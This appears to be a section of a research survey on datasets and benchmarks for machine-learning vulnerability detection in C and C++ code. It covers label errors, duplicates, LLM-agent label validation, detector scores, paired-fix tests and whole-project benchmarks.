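|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (one generated set) | 475,000 | 50% | C | Script |
| Devign | 26,037 | 46% | C | Commits chosen by keyword and vote |
| BigVul | 264,919 | 4.5% | C, C++ | Commits linked from CVE entries |
| CVEfixes (C and C++ part) | 168,089 | 5% | C, C++ | Commits linked from CVE entries |
| DiverseVul | 349,437 | 5.4% | C, C++ | Commits linked from security issues |
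| PrimeVul | 235,768 | 3.0% | C, C++ | Fix commits, stricter rules |

Errors in these labels affect much of the research on vulnerability detection. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 53 used BigVul, Devign or ReVeal, a similar dataset.

### How a fix commit mislabels a function

*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traces four labels in BigVul to a single fix in zstd, a compression library from Facebook. According to the CVE entry, an attacker could make the library write outside its output buffer if the buffer was smaller than recommended. The fix changed four functions. `ZSTD_buildCTable` got a missing check on the space left in the buffer, and the other three only got extra calls that print debugging messages. BigVul labels all four functions vulnerable, so three of the labels are wrong.

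Risse and colleagues looked for such errors in 100 randomly chosen functions labelled vulnerable in each of three datasets. Two security researchers read each fix and its CVE entry independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They sorted the wrong labels by cause:

| Finding | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really vulnerable | 47 | 39 | 65 |
| Wrong: the commit did not fix a security flaw | 27 | 13 | 1 |
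| Wrong: the function changed only because another one did | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| Wrong: the edit had nothing to do with the flaw | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| No decision | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When a commit isn't a security fix, the error arises in the first step, and every function the commit changed gets a wrong label. The other two causes arise in the second step. The callers of `copy_first` that change only to pass it a new size parameter are an example of one, and the debugging messages in zstd are an example of the other.

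Devign has the most errors of the first kind. Risse and colleagues attribute this to its builders' use of keywords alone, but Chen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both report that people reviewed the commits. Ding and colleagues think the reviewers were often wrong, so the 600 hours spent reviewing whole commits may not have made the labels very reliable.

Some label errors have other causes. A flaw can arise from several functions together, as when two parts of a program change the same data at the same time. In that case, no single function should be labeled vulnerable. A dataset entry can also be missing code. Zhang and Chen found a BigVul entry with only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the flaw was in the missing part.

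### How many labels are wrong

Croft and colleagues found that 20% of the labels they checked in Devign were wrong, 45.7% in BigVul and 71% in D2A. Later papers often quote this as a range of 20% to 71%, which is the share of labels that are inaccurate. The table compares several checks of functions labelled vulnerable, showing the share that the reviewers judged to be right:

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues (70 functions each) | Risse and colleagues (100 each) | Chen and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (up to 50 each) |
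|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 29% | – | – |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% |
| PrimeVul | – | – | 86% and 92%, depending on the rule |

The three figures for Devign differ too much to be chance. Croft and colleagues sampled only functions labelled vulnerable, although Risse and colleagues suggest the figures differ because Croft and colleagues also checked functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right. Zhang and Chen found all 70 of their BigVul functions among the 100 that Risse and colleagues had checked.

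The more likely explanation is that the reviewers used different definitions. Croft and colleagues could accept a label if the function called a vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that caused the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected functions when the flaw was spread across several of them. Croft's and Risse's groups gave the same verdict on only 77% of the BigVul functions that both had checked. All these checks found many wrong labels, but their rankings of the datasets differ. Croft's and Risse's groups judged Devign's labels better than BigVul's, while the figures from Chen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues put the two about level.

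PrimeVul's stricter rules help, but they produce a smaller dataset, with 6,968 vulnerable functions compared with DiverseVul's 18,945. They also discard some functions that were vulnerable.

### Copies and contradictions

Many datasets also contain the same function more than once. Croft and colleagues found that between 17% and 99% of the entries in their four datasets were duplicates. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, combined seven datasets, including BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. They started with 304,726 pairs, each consisting of a function before and after a fix, and compared the code with all spaces and line breaks removed:

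| Kind of duplicate | Pairs removed |
|---|---|
| The whole pair occurs more than once | 22,767 |
| The code is the same before and after the fix | 180,241 |
| The vulnerable code of one pair is the safe code of another | 973 |
| Pairs left | 100,745 |

The drop of two thirds looks worse than it is, because most of it comes from BigVul functions that the fixes never touched. Their code is the same before and after, and BigVul accounts for 177,842 of the 180,241 pairs with no change. The version of BigVul that Li and colleagues used has 188,635 entries, of which 10,900 are labelled vulnerable, leaving about 177,700 untouched functions. Without these, the total falls from about 127,000 to 100,745, or by roughly a fifth. Nearly all of that smaller drop comes from CVEfixes, where more than half of the pairs were repeats.

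The 973 contradictory pairs are few but harmful, because they give a model the same code with opposite labels. Zhang and Chen found many more when they compared whole datasets. Ignoring comments and spacing, they found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul were also labelled safe somewhere. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so merging datasets to get more training data also adds contradictions.

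Datasets also overlap. Li and colleagues found 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions in DiverseVul, so training a model on one and testing it on the other would reuse many of the same functions. The same function can also appear in both the training and test sets of a single dataset. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes had exact copies in its training set, as did 12.7% in BigVul and 3.3% in DiverseVul. Chen and colleagues had removed duplicates from DiverseVul, but they compared the functions without first standardizing the spacing.

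### Checking labels by triggering the flaws

People reading the same code can disagree about whether it is vulnerable, but an input that makes a function write outside its buffer is strong evidence that it is. In October 2026, Zhang and Chen published VulValidate, a method in which a language-model agent (Claude Opus 5.0) tries to trigger each flaw. They ran it on all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in their copies of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, which took about 20 minutes per function and cost $60,000 in total.

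The agent first builds the program as it was just before and just after the fix. It reads the change, works out what could go wrong, and picks a tool that can detect it. For memory errors, this is usually a sanitizer, which reports when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. The agent then writes inputs, runs the vulnerable version on them, and uses the results to improve the next attempt. If an input triggers a fault, the agent also runs it on the fixed version and checks whether the labelled function caused the fault or was only running when it occurred.

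In the zstd example, the agent shrank the output buffer until `ZSTD_buildCTable` wrote one byte past its end. The fixed version returned an error message instead. The other three functions, including their changed lines, ran without any fault.

A failed attack doesn't show that a function is safe, since the agent may have used the wrong input. To change a label to "safe", the agent needs evidence that the function and its disputed lines ran, that the attack targeted the suspected flaw, and that the tool could have detected that flaw. It must also explain, based on the code, why the original label was wrong. Otherwise the function stays undecided.

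| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label corrected | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Could not be tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The confirmed shares for BigVul and PrimeVul are close to what people found by reading samples. The two authors also reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts. They supported at least 90% of the confirmations and 92.6% of the corrections in each dataset, though they were applying their own criteria. Comparing the agent's verdicts with those of Risse and colleagues gives a more independent check. The two agreed on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, about as often as Risse and colleagues agreed with Croft and colleagues.

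Here, "confirmed" means that the labelled function has a real defect that the agent could trigger. The defect may not be the one in the CVE entry, the fix may not have removed it, and an attacker may have no way to reach it. This definition accounts for most of the disagreements with Risse and colleagues. In 17 of the 21 cases on BigVul, the agent confirmed a function that they had judged safe because they blamed the CVE's flaw on another function or thought that the commit wasn't a security fix.

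### What corrected labels do to detector scores

Zhang and Chen trained five detectors on the original labels and tested them on both the original and the corrected ones. They then trained the detectors again on the corrected labels. These are the F1 scores on BigVul:

| Detector | Original labels throughout | Same model, corrected test | Retrained, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
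| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

CodeT5 and LineVul are pre-trained Transformers, and the other three detectors are graph-based. ReVeal and Devign are each the name of both a detector and a dataset. On DiverseVul, where scores were already low, correcting the test labels lowered each detector's score by 0.05 to 0.09.

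CodeT5 fell so far on BigVul because its precision dropped from 94% to 48%. When Zhang and Chen removed the functions with corrected labels from the test, its precision was 80%, so about 40% of its alarms on the corrected test were on functions that VulValidate had cleared. The model had learned from the original labels to flag such functions, and the original test counted these alarms as correct.

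Retraining improved CodeT5 only on the functions with corrected labels, where it flagged fewer as vulnerable. With those functions removed from the test set, the retrained model scored 0.78 and the original 0.82. Zhang and Chen trained each model once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Wrong labels also harm training. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (2023) reports that wrong labels lowered detectors' F1 by 20.7% on average in the worst case, and that cleaning the data improved performance by 10.4% on average. But clean labels alone don't make a good detector. On a merged set of Zhang and Chen's corrected data, in which 3% of functions are vulnerable, the best model, CodeT5, found 39.7% of the vulnerable functions, and 44.7% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

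### VulSpot: recording how sure each label is

*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) introduced VulSpot in November. The dataset keeps many of the uncertain labels and marks how uncertain they are. It has 503,332 functions in 21 languages, and an automatic process adds new CVE entries every month. The C and C++ part has 283,361 functions, of which 5.6% are labelled vulnerable.

VulSpot gives each function it labels vulnerable a confidence level based on the commit and the CVE entry. Confidence is high if the commit changed only that function or the CVE entry names it. It is medium if the function is the only one changed in its file but the commit also changed other files. It is low if several functions in the file changed and the commit message names this one. VulSpot does not label the other changed functions in such files vulnerable. In the C and C++ part, 81% of the labels are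 high confidence, 17% medium and 3% low.

VulSpot records where each function labelled safe came from. In C and C++, 93% are functions that the fix left unchanged, and 6% are fixed versions of vulnerable functions. The rest are functions that the fix added and fixed versions that a later CVE entry showed were still flawed. VulSpot also marks code that appears with both labels and groups near copies (functions that share at least 80% of their five-token sequences).

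With these records, a researcher can test a detector on only the high-confidence labels, then on all of them, to see how much the uncertain ones change the score. Researchers can also use the groups of near copies to measure leakage. Ouchebara and Dupont found that when they split the C and C++ functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near copy in the training set, usually the function's own fixed version. They recommend putting older flaws in the training set and newer ones in the test set, and dropping near copies from the later sets.

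VulSpot assigns its confidence levels by rule, and Ouchebara and Dupont haven't yet checked by hand how accurate each level is. A high-confidence label can still be wrong, since a commit that changes one function may fix only part of a flaw. The Linux kernel started assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024, and it now supplies 75.1% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions. A smaller version of the dataset limits the kernel's share to 29.7%.

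### No proof that a function is safe

VulValidate and VulSpot mostly improve the label "vulnerable". The label "safe" has much weaker support, although it covers about 95% of the functions in most of these datasets. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence for a flaw by what it establishes. A label shows only that someone considered the function vulnerable, a fix shows that a developer changed the code to deal with the problem, and a working exploit shows that the faulty behaviour can happen.

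One input that triggers a flaw proves that a function is vulnerable, but even a million harmless inputs don't prove that it is safe. Risse and colleagues also note that in practice one can be certain that a flaw is present but never that none is. When VulValidate changes a label to "safe", the new label covers only the flaw the agent was looking for and the conditions it tested.

The safe labels in s-bAbI are an exception, because its programs are tiny and can contain only one kind of flaw. Some static analysers can also prove that a real program is free of a particular kind of flaw, but no analyser can decide this for every program. A proof about one function would also have to assume something about the code that calls it.

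In datasets built from fix commits, "safe" usually means that nobody has reported a flaw. DiverseVul labels 330,492 functions safe and 18,945 vulnerable. If 1% of the functions labelled safe had an undiscovered flaw, about 3,300 labels would be wrong. Finding one of these flaws would count as a false alarm in a detector's score.

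## What scores on single functions show about vulnerability detectors

Detectors learn from these labels, and their scores measure agreement with them. Nearly all detectors read one function, compute a probability that it is vulnerable, and flag it if the probability is above a threshold. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found that 88% defined vulnerability detection this way, including 95% of those from 2024.

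### From token networks to language models

The first neural detectors, such as VulDeePecker (2018), treated code as a sequence of tokens. Some used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and others used convolutional networks, which slide a small window along the tokens and respond to short patterns wherever they occur. A window of ten tokens could cover `dst[i] = src[i];` in `copy_first`, but not a check on `n` thirty lines earlier. Many early studies trained on synthetic programs like those in Juliet.

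Devign (2019) switched to graphs, taking as input a code property graph, which adds edges for execution order and data flow to the syntax tree. It uses a gated graph neural network, the type that Allamanis and colleagues used for variable misuse. ReVeal uses similar graphs and makes up for the shortage of vulnerable functions by creating artificial examples that lie between real ones.

The next detectors started from pre-trained networks. LineVul (2022) fine-tunes CodeBERT on labelled functions and uses its attention weights to flag suspicious lines. VulBERTa pre-trains a network of the same family on C and C++ code. More recently, researchers have given a function to a general language model and asked whether it is vulnerable, sometimes adding a few solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

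Reported scores varied a lot by dataset, and results on BigVul alone made the problem look nearly solved. On BigVul, LineVul reached an F1 of 0.91 and a later detector, DeepDFA, reached 0.96. The best published F1 was only 0.68 on Devign and 0.48 on DiverseVul.

### Cleaner labels and newer code

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul partly to find out how much of this would survive better data. Besides using stricter labels, they removed copies and split the functions by date. The oldest 80% are for training and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from one commit always stay together. They fine-tuned five pre-trained models on BigVul and on PrimeVul:

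| Model | F1: BigVul, tested on BigVul | F1: BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | F1: PrimeVul, tested on PrimeVul | Flaws missed on PrimeVul at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 90% |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 89% |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 89% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 90% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 92% |

Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul's test set than in BigVul, which lowers F1 even if a detector misses the same share of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones. With the same error rates as on BigVul, StarCoder2's F1 would have fallen by only about 0.1 on PrimeVul, a small part of the actual drop.

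The last column shows Ding and colleagues' metric, the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), for the models trained on PrimeVul. They raise a detector's threshold until it flags at most 0.5% of the safe functions, then count the share of vulnerable functions it misses, so a lower score is better. PrimeVul's test set has 25,216 safe functions and 695 vulnerable ones, so the limit allows 126 false alarms. UniXcoder would find about 75 of the vulnerable functions within that limit. On BigVul, CodeBERT missed 82% of the flaws at the same limit, despite its F1 of 0.63. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that developers differ in how many false alarms they will tolerate, and 0.5% is only one possible limit.

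Two changes to the training raised F1 from 0.21 to about 0.24, but the models still missed about 90% of the flaws. One change penalized mistakes on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily as other mistakes, and the other pushed the representations of vulnerable and safe functions apart.

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained four detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. The fourth dataset, ICVul, has 15,396 functions from security fixes, with extra filtering to remove doubtful commits. These are LineVul's F1 scores. The last row, computed from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, shows roughly what a detector would score by flagging everything:

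| Trained on | Tested on Juliet | Tested on Devign | Tested on BigVul | Tested on ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Devign | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| BigVul | 0 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| ICVul | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Flagging everything | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

LineVul clearly beats the last row only when it trains and tests on Juliet or on BigVul. Some scores that look like successful transfer come from flagging functions indiscriminately. After training on Devign, for example, LineVul flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions in ICVul, but only 39% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable, about the same share as in the whole test set.

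A detector that scores below the last row may still have learned something. When trained and tested on Devign, LineVul classified 67% of the functions correctly, whereas always answering "safe" would be correct for 54%.

Li and colleagues got a similar result with a different test set. Their benchmark, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. UniXcoder was right 77.6% of the time when trained and tested on BigVul, but 51.9% on BenchVul, where guessing would give 50%. It flagged 91% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions and nearly as many of the fixed ones.

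Li and colleagues used language-model agents to vet functions from seven public datasets and kept 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul was 76.7% after training on this set, compared with 64.7% after training on all seven datasets combined without vetting. Adding flaws written by language models to the training set raised accuracy to 87.4%, but some of BenchVul's own examples came from the same generator, so part of that gain may come from the model having learned the generator's style.

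Most of this work uses C and C++. Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and Dahlén (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on JavaScript, PHP, Java, Python and Go. F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, and the models wrongly flagged between 6% and 69% of safe functions. They did best on JavaScript, but 47% of the JavaScript functions in that dataset were vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.64.

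In the hardest test, Lu and Lagaisse collected 200 vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onwards in Linux and in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. They tested ReVeal and LineVul on all 13,326 functions in the affected files, including 263 vulnerable functions that the fixes had changed. The highest F1 was 0.09. LineVul trained on Devign flagged all 263 vulnerable functions, but it also flagged nearly everything else, and 98% of its alarms were false. Four language models given the same functions had F1 scores of at most 0.05. All four were released before May 2025, and Lu and Lagaisse limited the models' answers to 384 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

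### Whether one function is enough

A detector that sees only one function may not have the information it needs. Risse and colleagues tested this on 151 functions they had confirmed were vulnerable. For each one, two security researchers judged that a reader could not identify the flaw from the function's code alone.

For example, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by a number called `num_splits`, and the program crashes if a caller passes zero. The function's code alone doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero, because every caller might check the number first.

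Between 43% and 52% of the flaws in each dataset depended on what another function does, such as the value it returns. Another 40% to 47% depended on the arguments that callers pass, as in `copy_first`. The rest depended on things like global variables and type definitions.

Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a reasonable setting in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 and concluded that the usual test is badly defined, because the same function can be safe in one program and vulnerable in another.

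The two findings don't carry equal weight. Many C functions that take a pointer will crash if a caller passes a null one, so a determined researcher can be expected to find a harmful caller. A detector can also be useful without certainty. A function that copies `n` characters without a check is riskier than one with a check, and a reviewer would want to look at it first. The lack of context is a stronger objection to very high scores. If nobody can tell from the code whether the functions are vulnerable, a detector with an F1 of 0.96 on BigVul must be using something other than the flaws.

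These datasets contain mostly C code, and the result of 151 out of 151 may also be specific to that kind of code. Li and colleagues wanted BenchVul to contain only flaws that a reader can understand from one function. Seven researchers reviewed 275 of its pairs and accepted 92% as genuine, correctly labelled and self-contained. BenchVul covers several languages and includes weaknesses such as passwords written directly into the code, which are usually visible in a single function. Language models wrote some of its examples to be self-contained, so it doesn't show how common self-contained flaws are in real projects.

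### What word counts can score

To find out what else a detector might use, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, so it can't tell whether a check comes before or after a copy. The classifier uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

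| Dataset | Best published detector (F1) | Word counts only (F1) | Flagging everything (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Word counts alone gave an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul. They provide some evidence of a flaw, since a function that calls a risky copying routine is more likely to have one. But they can't show whether the code handles the risk properly, so the score suggests that BigVul's labels correlate with something much simpler than whether the code is secure.

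Accuracy is more informative than F1 on Devign, because flagging every function as vulnerable would give a higher F1 than the word-count classifier. Always answering "safe" would give an accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 63.2% for the word-count classifier and 67.6% for the best published detector. Word counts therefore account for over two thirds of the best detector's improvement over always answering "safe".

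DiverseVul is an exception, because the word counts did no better on it than flagging every function. They therefore can't explain how a small version of CodeT5 reached 0.48. CodeT5 may have used real signs of flaws or spurious features that depend on word order. Chen and colleagues split the data at random, so the model may also have remembered related functions from its training data. Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may have fewer spurious features to exploit, but they don't consider this proven.

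The experiment therefore shows that a model could get a high score on BigVul without detecting flaws. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that LineVul or DeepDFA did so. It also doesn't show that a model could do this on DiverseVul, where the reasons to doubt the scores are the missing context and the poor results on newer data.

### Testing a function against its own fix

Ding and colleagues' paired test makes many shortcuts useless. A model gets a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after its fix. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model that relies on the project, the topic or the general style of the code will tend to give both the same answer. There are four possible outcomes:

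| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | flagged | cleared |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged |

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five models on PrimeVul. The models got 1% to 3% of the pairs right, and in 84% to 88% of pairs they labeled both versions not vulnerable. GPT-4 got 5.1% right when shown two solved examples and 12.9% when told to reason step by step. Random guessing got 22.7% right, so Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing.

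Comparing a model's score on pairs with the score from guessing is misleading. Guessing gets about a quarter of the pairs right because it flags half of all functions. A model that flags most functions, or very few, would get fewer pairs right by chance.

### What a detector that knows nothing would score

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, use a better baseline, or null model. It flags every function with the same probability p, whatever the code contains. It therefore flags the vulnerable version with probability p and, independently, clears the fixed version with probability 1 − p. Multiplying the probabilities gives all four outcomes:

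- pair-correct = p(1 − p)
- both flagged = p²
- both cleared = (1 − p)²
- reversed = (1 − p)p

Pair-correct peaks at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and drops to 0 when the null model flags everything or nothing.

F1 behaves differently. Half of the functions in a set of pairs are vulnerable, and the null model flags both kinds equally often, so half of its alarms are right and its precision is 0.5. Its recall is p. Therefore

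F1 = (2 × 0.5 × p) / (0.5 + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

| Share of functions flagged (p) | Pair-correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The null model can raise its F1 just by flagging more functions, and it scores highest when it flags all of them.

The null model's pair-correct and reversed rates are equal for every p, so the difference between them is always zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this difference the net score. It equals the share of vulnerable versions a model flags minus the share of fixed versions it flags, because pairs with both versions flagged add equally to the two shares. GPT-4's net score was slightly better than guessing. When it reasoned step by step, it got 12.9% of the pairs right and reversed 8.3%, a net score of about 0.05.

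### Large language models on pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven language models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8, on five published sets of pairs and a larger set of their own. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. Pair-correct ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 and F1 from 0.36 to 0.68. These are the results on 1,000 pairs from their own set:

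| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| deepseek-r1 | 0.173 | 0.670 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.661 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| gpt-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.672 |
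| qwen3-coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.608 |

gpt-5.2 has the highest F1, but claude-opus-4.8 got more pairs right and has the higher net score. gpt-5.2 flagged 88% of all functions. A null model that flagged the same share would have an F1 of 0.64 and a pair-correct of 0.11, close to gpt-5.2's own scores. The difference is in the reversed pairs, which would make up 11% for the null model but only 2% for gpt-5.2. So gpt-5.2 does notice some fixes, though neither its F1 nor its pair-correct shows it.

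The same pattern held across all 42 combinations of a model and a set of pairs. F1 had a Spearman correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs where both versions were flagged. Its correlation with pair-correct was +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.46, so F1 and pair-correct may be unrelated.

Pair-correct can mislead too. On this measure, qwen3-8b, a small model, beat claude-opus-4.8 on four of the six sets, but it also reversed more pairs (11.2% compared with 1.9% in the table). Its lower net score suggests that chance accounts for more of its correct pairs.

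Accuracy is also computed on single functions, but it avoids the weakness of F1 when the test set is made up of complete pairs. In that case it equals 0.5 plus half the net score, so it gives the same information as the net score. For example, grok-4.3's net score of 0.217 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%. But accuracy is misleading on a dataset like BigVul, where few functions are vulnerable.

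Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran 61 smaller models with downloadable weights, for a total of 68. For 37 of the 68, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, 64 of them gave both versions the same answer more often than the null model predicts, so they weren't flagging at random. Their verdicts depended mostly on the code that the two versions share. Special training for security work didn't help the seven models that had it, which scored between −0.03 and +0.04.

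The low scores don't seem to come from how the answers were collected. Having another language model read each answer, instead of extracting the verdict automatically, changed pair-correct by a median of 0.001. Allowing gpt-5.2 32,768 tokens instead of 1,024 raised its score by 0.022, which is within the margin of error. But Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, and with 200 pairs they treat differences of 0.03 between models as noise.

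The bigger uncertainty is how many pairs anyone could get right, because nobody measured how well people do on them. The models see one function at a time, so missing context affects this test too. If the safety of `copy_first` depends on its caller, a model could reasonably label it safe both before and after a programmer adds a check, and the test would count the pair as wrong. Missing context is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Cichoń and Dmitruk could often use the models' internal activations to tell the two versions apart.

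### Other results on pairs

Most other published results are in the same range. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), earlier methods based on language models got between 8.3% and 10.6% of PrimeVul's pairs right. *SBVUL* (2026) cites 17.2% for VulInstruct, which looks up security rules drawn from earlier fixes. Cichoń and Dmitruk's survey of published scores lists 18.6% for VulTrial, which uses four copies of GPT-4o to simulate a trial over the code.

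Wang and Huang report a far higher score, 64% on 435 PrimeVul pairs, for a group of language-model agents that first writes a contract describing how the code should behave. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that no single model given only the function scores close to that. The contract may supply some of the information missing from the function, such as what its callers may pass.

Detectors can also be trained on pairs of a vulnerable function and its fix. *PatchCon* (2026) trains a detector to separate the two, and gives these pairs more weight than ordinary comparisons. *Reva* (2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations and reports about 66% accuracy on PrimeVul's pairs, equivalent to a net score of about 0.32. That is higher than any of the 68 prompted models reached on Cichoń and Dmitruk's own set. But the figure comes from cross-validation, in which each part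 of the training data serves in turn as the test set, so it is not a result on PrimeVul's newer test functions. The classifier may also have learned what fixes usually look like. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, for example, the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time.

Language models released since Cichoń and Dmitruk chose their seven may do better. But a higher pair score wouldn't show that a model flagged a function for the right reason. *SBVUL* therefore includes the exact statements an attacker could exploit in 200 hand-checked PrimeVul pairs. A detector gets credit for a vulnerable statement only if a second language model also accepts its explanation of the flaw.

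## Testing vulnerability detection on whole projects and with working proofs

A model given only one function can't check what the rest of the program does, and it may correctly answer "vulnerable" for the wrong reason. Newer tests provide the surrounding project, require an explanation of the flaw, or require an input that triggers it.

### A flaw that spans two functions

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, built a benchmark from 1,000 known flaws, mostly in C and C++ projects. They explain it with a real case, cut down here:

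```c
void *mutt_mem_calloc(size_t nmemb, size_t size) {
    if (!nmemb || !size)
        return NULL;
    ...
}

int nntp_fetch_headers(...) {
    struct NntpData *nntp_data = ctx->data;
    fc.messages = mutt_mem_calloc(length, 1);
    if (rc == 0) {
        if (!fc.messages[idx]) ...
    }
    snprintf(..., fc.messages[idx], nntp_data->group);
}
```

If `length` is 0, `mutt_mem_calloc` returns a null pointer. `nntp_fetch_headers` stores it in `fc.messages` and then tries to read through it, which crashes the program. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that check `fc.messages` right after the call. Someone who reads only `nntp_fetch_headers` can't know that the call may return null. The function has 67 direct callers and callees, but only `mutt_mem_calloc` matters here.

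Sun and colleagues record the explanation of each flaw as a root cause chain, which is a pair (Λ, Φ). Λ is a set of statements. It contains the key statements, which create or trigger the flaw, and supporting statements, which connect them. Here the key statements are `return NULL` and the two lines that read `fc.messages[idx]`. Φ is a set of conditions:

- **Source:** `mutt_mem_calloc` returns a null pointer.
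- **Propagation:** `nntp_fetch_headers` assigns that pointer to `fc.messages`.
- **Sink:** the program reads through `fc.messages`.

The condition `rc == 0` is not in Φ, because the last line crashes the program even when `rc` has another value.

A language model builds the chains. It reads the web pages linked from the flaw's CVE entry, starts from the lines the fix changed, and queries a static analyser for related code until it can explain what each relevant function does. Sun and colleagues discard any statement that doesn't match the source code exactly. Three people checked 100 chains against their own analysis. On average, these chains contained 87.8% of the key statements, and 98 had the right conditions.

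A model then receives every function, type definition or other block that contains a statement from the chain. This context has a median length of 2,200 tokens and includes 97.4% of the key statements. Contexts built by including whole files, or all callers and callees, were 3 to 100 times as long but covered fewer key statements.

In 70.3% of the samples, the relevant code spans more than one function. In the other 30% or so, a single function contains all of it, whereas Risse and colleagues judged that none of their 151 flaws could be recognized from one function. The standards probably differ, since a chain has to explain how the flaw works, while Risse and colleagues also asked whether any caller could trigger it.

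### When a report counts as finding the flaw

The example contains another possible null pointer. If `ctx->data` is null, reading `nntp_data->group` on the last line also crashes the program. A model that reports this problem has missed the flaw that the developers fixed, but most benchmarks would still give it credit. Sun and colleagues sort the existing criteria into four types:

| Criterion | A report counts if it | Result in this example |
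|---|---|---|
| Existence | flags the code as vulnerable | Accepts the report about `nntp_data` |
| Location | points to the right file, function or statement | Accepts it, because both pointers are used on the last line |
| Category | names the right type of weakness | Accepts it, because both are null pointer errors |
| Reasoning | follows the same steps as a reference explanation | Can reject a correct report that starts from the crash and works backwards |

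ChainVul instead uses the language model GPT-5.5 to judge whether a report cites every key statement and satisfies every condition, in any order. Applied strictly, this rule would reject a report that cites only one of the two lines that read `fc.messages[idx]`, although either line can crash the program.

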